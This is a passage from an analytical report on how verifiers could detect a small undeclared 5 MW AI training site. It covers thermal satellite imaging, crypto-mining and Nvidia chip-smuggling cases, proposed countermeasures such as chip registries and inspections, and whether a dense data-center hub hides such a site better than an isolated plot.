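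By day, sunlight hides even that small difference. Midday sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, so a pale roof that absorbs 30 percent of it takes in 300 watts per square meter, 50 times as much as the computers supply from below.

The rest of the heat leaves through the cooling equipment. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) gives the temperature of the air from such equipment as 14 to 25°F (8 to 14°C) above the surroundings. Air is mostly transparent at the wavelengths these satellites use, so what they can detect is mainly the warm metal of the chillers. Suppose that five chillers cover 125 square meters in all and are 11°C warmer than everything around them. If they all fall within one pixel, they raise its average temperature by roughly

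ΔT(pixel) = 11°C × 125 m² ÷ (area of the pixel)

The size of a pixel therefore determines almost everything.

| Source of thermal images | Pixel width | Effect of the 5 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's MODIS, processed to a finer grid | 500 m | 0.006°C in one pixel |
| Landsat | 100 m | 0.14°C in one pixel |
| NASA's ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 0.28°C in one pixel |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Full 11°C in about 10 pixels |

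*HeatMat* (2026), which uses Landsat to check a simulation of city temperatures, puts the satellite's accuracy at about 3°C, roughly 20 times the site's effect. Comparisons within a single image can be more precise, but neighboring roofs can easily differ by several degrees because of their color or material. The two Landsat satellites now in service together pass over a place every eight days, so they would have four or five chances to image the site during a 39-day training run. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, returns about every four days and would have nine or ten chances, minus any cloudy days.

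Teague and colleagues note that HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, works by day and night, and that satellites designed to measure absolute temperatures produce much coarser images. HotSat-2 is therefore better at showing that one object is warmer than its neighbor than at measuring how warm either is. That may be enough to find chillers that are running. Night images should work best because, as *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) explains, surface temperatures follow air temperatures more closely at night. During the day, the two differ most over bare and built-up ground.

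SatVu has shown what such images look like, although only for a very large site. In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest data centers in the country. The mine's cooling systems and substations are visible, and the company said the image showed which parts of the campus were active and which were dormant (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu also promises customers that they can detect the date a data center starts up, regardless of the weather. Startup dates would be valuable to a verifier, but the promise about weather is doubtful because thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light, and Singapore is often cloudy.

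No public test shows how reliably HotSat-2 can pick out a 5 MW site. By the calculation above, ten warm pixels on an isolated warehouse should be visible on a clear night. That would be a good reason to ask what was inside, especially if the pixels stayed warm night after night.

### Heat around data-center clusters

In a hub, the coarser satellites' 100-meter pixels can also include parts of two data centers. If a 50 MW neighbor has ten times as many chillers, a normal change in its workload could change its heat output by more than the small site emits in total. HotSat-2's pixels are small enough to separate the two buildings, but both would have warm chillers, like most of the buildings nearby, so the small site would no longer look unusual.

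Researchers at Arizona State University measured how far data-center heat travels in the Phoenix area. Between June and October 2025, they drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four data centers at the same time. The smallest was a 36 MW building in Mesa, and the largest was a 169 MW colocation campus in Chandler. Downwind air was on average 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer than upwind air, and at most 4°F (2.2°C) warmer. They detected the warming up to a third of a mile away.

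Even the Mesa building has about seven times the power of the 5 MW site. As a rough guide, if warming scales with heat, a site that size would raise the temperature downwind by about 0.1°C on average. Its plume could also mix with warm air from any larger data center within a third of a mile. Temperature surveys on the ground are therefore poorly suited to counting the buildings in a cluster, though they work well for studying its effect on its neighbors.

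In a much-publicized study, *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) used MODIS satellite data from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid, to compare land temperatures before and after data centers opened. They found an average rise of about 2°C, and a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away. If computers caused that much warming, even a satellite with coarse resolution could help find them.

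The blogger Andy Masley argues that the study mostly measured what happens when any building replaces grass, and that exhaust heat could explain at most 1 percent of the warming. A rough calculation supports him. The heat from a 100 MW data center, spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers, comes to 1.6 watts per square meter. That is less than 0.2 percent of midday sunlight and far too little to warm the whole area by 1°C. Uptime Institute notes that the study implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat from cooling systems, but a new warehouse with a large parking lot might produce a similar result.

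Marinoni and colleagues also left out data centers in dense urban areas, because factories, roads and home heating affect temperatures there too. Of more than 11,000 locations in their database, 8,472 were outside such areas. Their results therefore don't cover many of the places a verifier would need to check in a hub.

Sites that generate their own electricity may also be visible through their pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that NASA's TEMPO instrument detected nitrogen oxides from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis that draws nearly 1,000 MW. Each TEMPO pixel covers about 9 square kilometers. A 5 MW site with similar gas turbines would emit roughly one two-hundredth as much nitrogen oxide, and a site on grid power would normally emit it only when its operator ran backup generators.

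### From a data center to a training site

Even a perfect search would only produce a list of data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and expect some data centers to be confused with other industrial buildings. They suggest thermal images could help identify data centers in use, because chips that run and need cooling around the clock may keep a building within a narrow temperature range. But cloud servers and cryptocurrency miners also run around the clock. The best-known thermal image of a working data center, from Rockdale, shows a site that was mining bitcoin.

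The amount of cooling relative to the building's size is a better clue to AI chips. The densely packed racks in the worked example need far more cooling per square meter than a room of ordinary servers. An analyst could notice this at a small, separate building. In a shared building, the landlord's cooling equipment serves every tenant, and images don't show whose heat it is removing.

Epoch AI mostly relies on evidence other than images to estimate which chips are in a data center. If a company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. This works for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases it tracks, but not for an unknown tenant.

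Knowing which chips a site has also would not show what they are used for. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers sites that experiment on, train or deploy models, and these activities can all use the same hardware and give off the same heat. The pattern that might distinguish training repeats about once a second, which is too fast for a satellite that takes one picture every few days to record.

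In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite, aerial and infrared images to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A small warehouse with five chillers running through a January night would be an obvious place to inspect. In Loudoun County, the same images would show many buildings already known to be data centers, and the next step would be to ask the landlords for their tenants' names.

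## How hidden loads and diverted chips have been found

There is no well-documented public case of anyone finding an undeclared AI training site of a few megawatts in a data-center hub. The closest comparisons are cryptocurrency miners and chip smugglers. Miners fill ordinary buildings with computers that run day and night, and many have had reasons to hide. Smugglers buy and move the same chips an AI developer needs.

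### Miners who stole electricity

In November 2025, Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that the national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises mining cryptocurrency with stolen power since 2020. The company had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or roughly 333,000 ringgit per site. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that average loss would pay for about five and a half days of power at a 5 MW site, so most of these mines were probably much smaller. Many were in shops and houses.

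Electricity theft exposes even small loads because it leaves a gap in the electricity company's accounts. Suppose a transformer delivers 500 kW to a street, the customers' meters add up to 350 kW, and the wires lose 25 kW as heat. The other 125 kW is going to somebody who isn't paying, and the company knows which street to search. Malaysian officials have flown drones with thermal cameras over shops and empty houses to find the exact buildings. A tenant who pays for 5 MW leaves no such gap, even though that load is 40 times the stolen 125 kW.

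A British case shows that other clues can matter too. In May 2021, police in Sandwell, in the English West Midlands, raided an industrial unit that they suspected was a cannabis farm. They had heard that people came and went at all hours, and a police drone had recorded a lot of heat. They found no plants, but about 100 mining computers, which would have drawn perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 MW, and an illegal connection to the grid. A 5 MW site would give off far more heat than the drone detected, but the police already knew which building to look at.

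### Miners who paid their bills

China banned cryptocurrency mining in mid-2021. Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin computing from the records of mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and log the internet address each one connects from. The estimate fell to almost nothing in July and August, jumped to 22 percent in September, and was still 21 percent in January 2022. The researchers suspected that many miners had stayed in China and disguised their locations for those two months.

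Bitcoin mining used at least 10 GW worldwide at the time, so a fifth of it was about 2 GW, as much as 400 sites of 5 MW each. This prohibited computing was still running half a year after the ban, in a country whose government controls the grid. It's unclear how much of it the authorities had missed, since some local officials may have known about the mines and left them alone. The pool records gave only rough locations, and an AI developer has no reason to join a mining pool.

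In the United States, where cryptocurrency mining is legal, EIA had identified 137 mining sites by January 2024. The sites whose size it could establish had a combined maximum draw of about 10,275 MW, an average of at least 75 MW each. EIA relied heavily on public information, which is plentiful for large companies that want investors to know their capacity. A 5 MW operator that didn't publicize its capacity could easily be missing from such a list. When EIA tried to require miners to answer a survey, a mining company and a trade group sued, and the agency withdrew the survey.

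A cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming, attracted attention even though it paid for its power. MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, bought the land in June 2022, within a mile of a nuclear missile base. Microsoft, which had a data center next door, reported the mine that August to the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, according to *The New York Times*. President Biden ordered the owners to sell in May 2024, 21 months after the report. Microsoft was worried about who owned the mine and how close it was to the base. A 5 MW tenant would be several times smaller than the mine, and with an unremarkable owner it would give its neighbors much less to report.

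### Servers that passed through Singapore

Miners can buy their machines from many sellers, but AI developers depend on a few chip designers and server makers, which often ask buyers who will use the equipment. A prosecution in Singapore centers on false answers to that question.

According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Investigators' preliminary finding was that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off, and police charged three men in February 2025, about 15 months after the earliest alleged false statement. In that time, the 5 MW site in the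 worked example could have passed even California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The case has grown since then. On July 1, 2026, police announced charges against four companies and said they had frozen or seized about 56 million Singapore dollars in assets, nearly all of it one house. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). On November 13, police charged a fifth person over 917 servers that two other companies had acquired from Aperia in 41 transactions. Five people and six companies now face charges (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips fraud*).

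Those 917 servers are about as many as a small training site would need. If each held eight AI chips, a common design, and each chip needed about 1 kW, as Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the servers would together draw about 7.3 MW.

Records at the other end of the supply chain have also exposed buyers. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Chinese government filings link servers bought by an Aperia company to an AI firm in Shanghai. Bloomberg did not say how the firm got them. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports similar records for universities under US trade restrictions. Public bodies often have to document their purchases, but a private AI developer may leave no records that outsiders can read.

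A related inquiry shows that progress can be slow even when investigators know the company's name. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had helped move Nvidia chips to China. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US agents visited its premises. The department put the company on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

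Singapore had been investigating on its own since February 2025 but learned of the American interest only on the day of the visit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Police are trying to find out whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia were then sent to another country. They need records from abroad, but the ministry says Super Micro has cooperated only to a limited extent and repeated requests to US authorities have produced little. In February 2026, police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed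 after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on November 24 that the investigation continues.

Singapore's tight control over new data centers made no difference in these cases, because the servers left the country. A billing address does not reliably show where chips are. According to AsiaOne, a minister said in early 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, although companies there were paying for far more.

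### Which clues would expose a paying tenant

The table sorts the cases by what exposed them.

| What exposed it | Case | Size and setting | Time taken | Would it expose a paying, permitted tenant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen electricity | Malaysian mines | Mostly far below 5 MW; shops and houses | Unknown | No |
| Suspicious visits and a thermal image from a drone | Sandwell mine | Perhaps 0.1–0.3 MW; industrial estate | Unknown | Possibly in a warehouse, rarely in a data center |
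| A neighboring company | Cheyenne mine | Tens of megawatts; beside a data center and a missile base | 2 months to a report, 23 to an order | Only if the neighbor had some other concern |
| Mining-pool records | Chinese mines after the ban | About 2 GW in total; many places | 2 to 3 months after the ban | No |
| Public information | 137 US mines | At least 75 MW on average; many places | Varied | Only if the operator sought publicity |
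| An anonymous tip, then purchase records | Aperia servers | 917 servers, perhaps 7 MW; in transit | About 15 months to the first charges | Yes, if the buyer had lied to a supplier |
| Sales records and a site visit | Megaspeed | Not published; Singapore and Malaysia | About two years or more to a blacklisting | Yes, if export controls covered the chips |

A tenant that pays its bills, has its permits and buys its chips honestly would escape most of these methods. Its staff could still talk and its suppliers would know what they had sold, but neither would have an obvious reason to contact the authorities.

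The table is also a biased sample, because it contains only cases that somebody found. For example, if there were 100 hidden sites and half stole electricity, investigators who found 80 percent of the thieves and 10 percent of the others would have 40 cases of theft and 5 of paying customers. The other 45 paying sites would still be running undetected. But because 89 percent of the known cases would involve theft, a reader of the case files might conclude that hidden sites usually steal power and usually get caught. The real detection rates are unknown, so the cases can show which clues work but not how often hidden sites escape detection.

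Miners are an imperfect guide to how AI trainers would behave. A 5 MW mine needs only a few million dollars' worth of machines, and at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about $3.5 million a year, so stealing power can greatly increase its profits. For the 5 MW AI site, the same annual bill is less than 3 percent of the $136 million initial cost, so its owner would have little reason to risk discovery by stealing power. Miners also stop when mining becomes unprofitable, whereas a company or government that wants a particular AI model may carry on at a loss.

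These differences make electricity less useful as evidence against AI developers and purchases more useful. Mining machines are cheap and plentiful, while AI chips are expensive, come from a few suppliers and often need an export license. The Singapore cases are therefore a better guide than the Malaysian ones to how investigators might find an AI site.

### Six countermeasures, ranked

Verification researchers have proposed several measures for sites that meters and satellites miss. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May, finds that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while each of their sites stayed below every proposed registration threshold. The finding comes from a simulation, and its results for the largest runs extrapolate far beyond any published experiment. Rahman then rates six possible countermeasures:

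| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against a state | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration rules that also count chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice ("challenge") inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
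| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and none of the measures is rated "high" against a state. The researcher also assumed that the developer runs many sites. A single 5 MW site has fewer staff and makes fewer purchases, so some of the ratings are probably too high for it.

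### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, from manufacture to disposal. It would work in much the same way for large and small sites, which is its great advantage. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips enter monitored sites, and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as sites shrink. Tracking new chips should remain effective for longer, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need.

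Older chips are the hardest to trace. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could identify many of the other owners but might still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough chips for almost 600 sites like the 5 MW example. Even a known owner may have chips in several countries, so an ownership record is not enough to locate the building that holds them.

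Location checks could help close that gap. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t ÷ 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. An answer after one millisecond proves that the chip is within 150 kilometers. That is enough to show that a chip is somewhere around Frankfurt, for example, but not which of the area's data centers it is in. The check would be much better at catching a chip that had left the country than one that had moved across town.

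Rahman warns that today's chips lack this function and that many cannot get it through an update, so the gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. The proposed US Chip Security Act would require exporters to protect chips against diversion, possibly through location signals, on-site audits or statements from the companies. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites a congressman who says Nvidia representatives told him they could do it. In mid-November, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense act.

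A registry would also be only as reliable as the governments that ran it. A state that makes its own chips could leave some of them out. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the United States and China, for example, would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Rewards for insiders

Whistleblowers could report a site even if it produced no unusual physical evidence. Rahman recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would set up a similar program for violations of the export rules on AI chips and let people report anonymously. Members of Congress introduced the bill in both chambers in 2025, and Rahman reported in May 2026 that the Senate had passed it. It would also need the House's approval and the president's signature to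 become law.

Rahman rates whistleblowing highly against non-state groups because a network of hundreds of sites needs a large workforce. The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. If each of *n* people who know about a site has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting the site within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent with 300 people but only 14 percent with 15. Over a single 39-day run, the chance with 15 people would be 1.6 percent. The 1 percent is arbitrary, and a reward for reporting would presumably raise it, but a site with 24 racks does not need many staff.

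Insiders also have to recognize that something is wrong. A technician who replaces cables in a colocation hall may know that the chips are training a model without knowing whether the developer has reported the run. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would not cover an undeclared run on legally purchased chips, so Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. Those laws didn't help the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who wanted to warn about AI risks in 2024, because what worried them was legal.

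When a state is behind the concealment, the main problem is that informants may have nowhere safe to go. A US agency can promise a reward to an engineer in another country, but it can't protect that engineer from arrest.

### Money trails and short-notice inspections

Financial investigators could look for the hardware purchases. Rahman argues that they would easily spot a private company in a market economy spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on hardware. The 5 MW site falls below that range at $136 million, and plenty of cloud companies now place orders of this size. An auditor would need to check whether the buyer's declared data centers could account for all the chips it had paid for. A state can be harder to audit because it can pay from a secret budget or through companies it controls. Foreign records can also be difficult to get, as the Singapore police have found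 even in an ordinary fraud case.

Inspections could settle many of these doubts if the operator gets little warning. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill refers only to "periodic" audits and argues that inspectors must come at random or at very short notice. Otherwise, an operator could move the evidence before they arrive. The bill also lets the Commerce Department choose a different safeguard, so it might not lead to any inspections.

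Rahman cites the US and Russian inspections under New START, the two countries' last nuclear arms treaty. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but they stopped in 2020. They are an encouraging example of rivals opening sensitive sites to each other, although each country had declared those sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel because it lets a member request a challenge inspection of any suspected site in another member's territory. No member has used that right, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. A verifier that suspected one tenant in a Frankfurt colocation building might hesitate for the same reason.

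A state can also refuse or delay entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a treaty could treat refusal as a violation, and nuclear inspectors already draw a similar inference. This would discourage refusal, but the verifier would still have to choose the right building before asking to enter. Once inside, inspectors would need access to the computers' records, because they could not tell what idle AI chips had been doing a month earlier just by looking at them.

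### Baker and colleagues' six layers

Because each measure has gaps, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a violation that gets past one may still fail at another:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what each chip has done, for confidential checking | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
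| Network taps | Compare the data that chips exchange with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that declared work accounts for all the computing at a site | Needs new sensors and trusted computers to analyze the data |
| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
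| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what employees say | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the results |

The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers substantially improve them. They treat satellite images and other public information as less robust supplements.

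Taps and sensors also need to be attached to the equipment, so somebody has to know where it is. They would be most useful in a declared data center, where they could show that a tenant had switched from answering customers' questions to training a model. For an undeclared building, a verifier would depend much more on informants, intelligence agencies and records of chip sales.

Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 5 MW site, with about 1,710 chips and a 39-day run, falls just below that scale.

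## Whether a dense hub hides a site better than an isolated plot

Most of the methods described so far depend on what surrounds the site. An image analyst might wonder about five large chillers beside a lone warehouse, but would hardly notice them on a Loudoun County street lined with data centers. A hub therefore seems to hide a small site better, but it also has more people who can recognize a data center and have reasons to watch for new ones.

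### Cover and scrutiny

The argument that a hub hides a site better is that the site resembles its neighbors. A hub has hundreds of buildings with chillers, rows of generators and a load that stays nearly constant day and night. Elsewhere, a constant load is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power use in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. The exceptions they list are data centers, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, buildings with a lot of refrigeration, and factories that run without a break. Server deliveries and secrecy about tenants are also routine in a hub. An observer who correctly identifies a building there as a data center may learn nothing useful, because data centers are expected. An isolated site, by contrast, may be the only 5 MW customer on its feeder and the only building for miles with fans that run all night.

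The argument against hiding in a hub is that many people there know data centers and could notice an unusual one. Dominion Energy has a team for data-center customers, and Northern Virginia's brokers could hardly overlook a newcomer who wanted almost half of the market's 10.8 MW of free space. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that interviews with the many people who set up and run data centers, including AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, could reveal undeclared sites. In a hub, a cooling technician may work in a dozen data centers a year and would notice an odd one. An electrician who wires an isolated warehouse may never have seen a data center and so would have nothing to compare it with. A remote county may also lack brokers, a trade press and a residents' group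 that reads planning applications.

### The same search in two places

To see when look-alikes matter, suppose a verifier has a method that flags 90 percent of data centers and mistakenly flags 0.1 percent of other buildings. These rates are illustrative, and 90 percent is high for a 5 MW site, since Clymer's image classifier missed all four sites below 10 MW in its sample.

In a rural district with 5,000 buildings, one of which is the hidden site, the method wrongly flags about five buildings and has a 90 percent chance of flagging the site. That makes about 5.9 flags on average, so each flagged building has about a 15 percent chance of being the site.

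Suppose instead that the site is in a hub with the same number of ordinary buildings and 300 other data centers. The method also flags 270 of those data centers. If the verifier has a complete register, it can subtract them all, which leaves the same 5.9 flags as in the rural case. If the register lacks 30 percent of the data centers, the method flags 81 of the 90 that are unlisted.

| Setting | Flags on unlisted data centers | False flags on ordinary buildings | Average flags in all | Chance that a given flag is the site |
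|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural district | 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 15% |
| Hub, complete register | 0 | 5 | 5.9 | 15% |
| Hub, register lacks 30% | 81 | 5 | 86.9 | 1% |
| Hub, no register | 270 | 5 | 275.9 | 0.3% |
| Hub, complete register, site inside a listed building | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The general formula is

P = h ÷ (h + fB + huD)

where *h* is the share of data centers that the method flags, *f* is the share of ordinary buildings it flags by mistake, *B* is the number of ordinary buildings, *D* is the number of other data centers, and *u* is the share of those that the register lacks.

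If only six of the 300 data centers are missing from the register, the chance per flag drops from 15 to 8 percent. The first EU returns appear to fall short by 27 percent in Germany and 56 percent in the Netherlands, and gaps that large would reduce the chance to 1.1 and 0.6 percent.

A better detection method would help much less in the hub than in the rural district. If the false-alarm rate fell tenfold, to 0.01 percent, the chance that a flag marks a hidden site would rise from 15 to 64 percent in the rural district. In the hub with the 30 percent gap, it would stay at about 1 percent, because nearly all the flags there correctly identify ordinary data centers. A regulator in Northern Virginia would therefore gain more from a good list of data centers than from a better satellite.

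Where no official register exists, a commercial directory can partly substitute for one. Axios' *Phoenix City Council to consider zoning policy for data centers* (2025) cites a count by the research firm Baxtel of 164 data centers in Arizona, mostly around Phoenix. Excluding those from the flagged sites would remove many flags. But directories best cover companies that want customers to find them, so a bank's private server room may be missing for reasons unrelated to AI.

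The rural result also depends on the verifier already knowing which district to search. If the site could be in any of 17 such districts, the method would produce about 85 false flags, and the chance that a given flag was the site would be 1 percent, the same as in the hub with the incomplete register. A country may have hundreds of such districts. Rural areas also have buildings that resemble data centers, such as cold stores and telephone exchanges. If the district contained 20 of these and the method wrongly flagged them 90 percent of the time, the chance would fall from 15 percent to just under 4 percent.

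### What it costs to check a flag

A flag with only a 1 percent chance of being right can still be useful if checking it is affordable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a two-step strategy that starts with a cheap method that raises many false alarms, then uses an expensive but reliable one on the places it flags. Baker compares this to testing pooled samples from many people for a disease and then retesting individuals from the positive pools.

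A domestic regulator might follow up 87 flags with 87 letters to building owners and a few dozen visits. Most of the owners would turn out to run ordinary data centers missing from the register. The regulator could add those to the register, and the next search would produce about six flags. The regulator would have to do most of this work only once, provided it kept up with new construction.

A foreign verifier would find the same list much harder to check. If a treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, as New START did, checking six flags would take four months and checking 87 almost five years. The site could reach 10^25 FLOP in only 39 days.

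An unlisted data center is more suspicious where the law requires it to be listed, as Baker notes of undeclared nuclear facilities. An unlisted 5 MW center in Frankfurt at least breaches the energy-reporting rules, unless an exemption applies. Northern Virginia has no comparable register, so an unlisted center there breaks no such rule. A treaty could cover much smaller sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposed agreement on superintelligence would put clusters of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. The 5 MW site has 270 times that much computing power, so an inspector who found it undeclared would not need to prove that it was training anything.

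### A site inside a listed building

The last row of the table is the most difficult case for a verifier. If the site is a tenant in a registered data center, subtracting the registered buildings also removes the one that houses the site. Every remaining flag is then a false positive, and a more complete register makes this outcome more likely.

To find the site, the verifier would have to search tenants instead of buildings. Suppose the 300 listed data centers have ten tenants each, and landlords' records allow a test that flags 90 percent of tenants who train AI models and 0.1 percent of the rest. If nobody else in the hub trains models, the test flags about four tenants, each with a 23 percent chance of being the target. If 60 other tenants are lawfully training models, the test flags 54 of them too, and the chance drops to 1.6 percent. With a complete register of declared training runs,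 the verifier could exclude those runs and restore the chance to 23 percent, much as a register of data centers lets it exclude known buildings. No hub has a complete register of training runs.

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar division between declared and undeclared sites. Under its older agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on nuclear plants declared by governments. Baker reports that this system repeatedly failed to detect secret plants, and that Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons in the early 1990s using hidden facilities. Newer agreements let inspectors visit suspected locations almost anywhere in a country. The IAEA still learns of suspect sites mainly from national intelligence agencies, because it has no comprehensive process of its own for finding them. Baker finds no known major failures of the stronger system, though some secret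 plants could remain undetected.

This record suggests that a treaty body could more easily catch a tenant in a declared data center than an isolated undeclared building, as long as the treaty let inspectors examine tenants' machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adapting an IAEA practice in which inspectors compare a plant with its declared design. In a data center, this could reveal a hidden room full of chips, but it would not help with a tenant in an ordinary hall that matched the plans. Inspectors would therefore also need the meters and network taps that Baker and colleagues propose.

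Without such access, the hub hides a tenant well. A foreign government with only satellite images might prefer to search for an isolated warehouse than for one tenant in a hub.

### Whether local opposition reaches a small site

Residents and local politicians in several hubs now watch data centers closely. Loudoun County's Board of Supervisors voted 7–2 in 2025 to end automatic approval of data centers. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles* explains that developers now face public hearings before both the Planning Commission and the Board. The Planning Commission had recommended against the change after a long review, according to Loudoun Wildlife Conservancy (2026), a local conservation group. That a wildlife group tracks zoning votes suggests that many people in the county follow the subject.

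Loudoun County's *Phase 1* summary lists three kinds of industrial district where the new requirement applies and mentions no minimum size. A new 5 MW data center in one of them would apparently need the same hearings as a 500 MW campus. The county's resolution exempted some applications submitted before February 12, 2025, so data centers approved under the old process may still be opening. A second phase also covers substations and backup power. The project manager said the final vote could come in December 2026 but might slip into 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*.

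Scrutiny also varies within the Northern Virginia hub. Neighboring Prince William County has a special zone where developers can build some data centers without a board vote. The county's *DPA2026-00006* (2026) records that the board began revising the zone's rules in March and told staff to pause the work in May.

Phoenix's city council unanimously adopted its special-permit rule, along with noise limits, according to ABC15's *Phoenix adopts data center regulations, sets noise limits and zoning requirements*. Economic development officials had warned of dire effects. AZBEX's *Phoenix Council Votes for Data Center Restrictions* reports that supporters complained about data centers' few jobs, their power and water use, and their effect on neighborhood character. None of these complaints is about AI training. A 5 MW tenant in an existing building would add no new structure and little noise,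 so it would give these residents almost nothing to object to.

The City of Phoenix says its zoning code had not explicitly addressed data centers because they used to be about the size of an office or a telecommunications building. Residents became concerned when the buildings grew, but a 5 MW site is still about the original size and looks like the kind that Phoenix ignored for decades.

A definition can also leave small sites out. City of Phoenix's *Staff Report* (2025), from two months before the vote, proposed that a computer facility not count as a data center if it took up no more than 10 percent of the floor area on a property, served the owner's own business, and did not lease services to others. The worked example's 120-square-meter computer room would meet the 10 percent limit on a property with 1,200 square meters of floor area. The council adopted a modified version of the staff's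 proposals, but the draft shows that floor area is a weak measure, because a room that covers a tenth of a modest building can now draw several megawatts.

European hubs have had similar disputes. In 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers for about a year. The Dutch government later restricted data centers nationally, but only those that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 MW, 14 times the power of the worked example. Frankfurt has drawn up a plan to steer new data centers into designated areas, so a data center stands out more elsewhere in the city than inside one of those areas.

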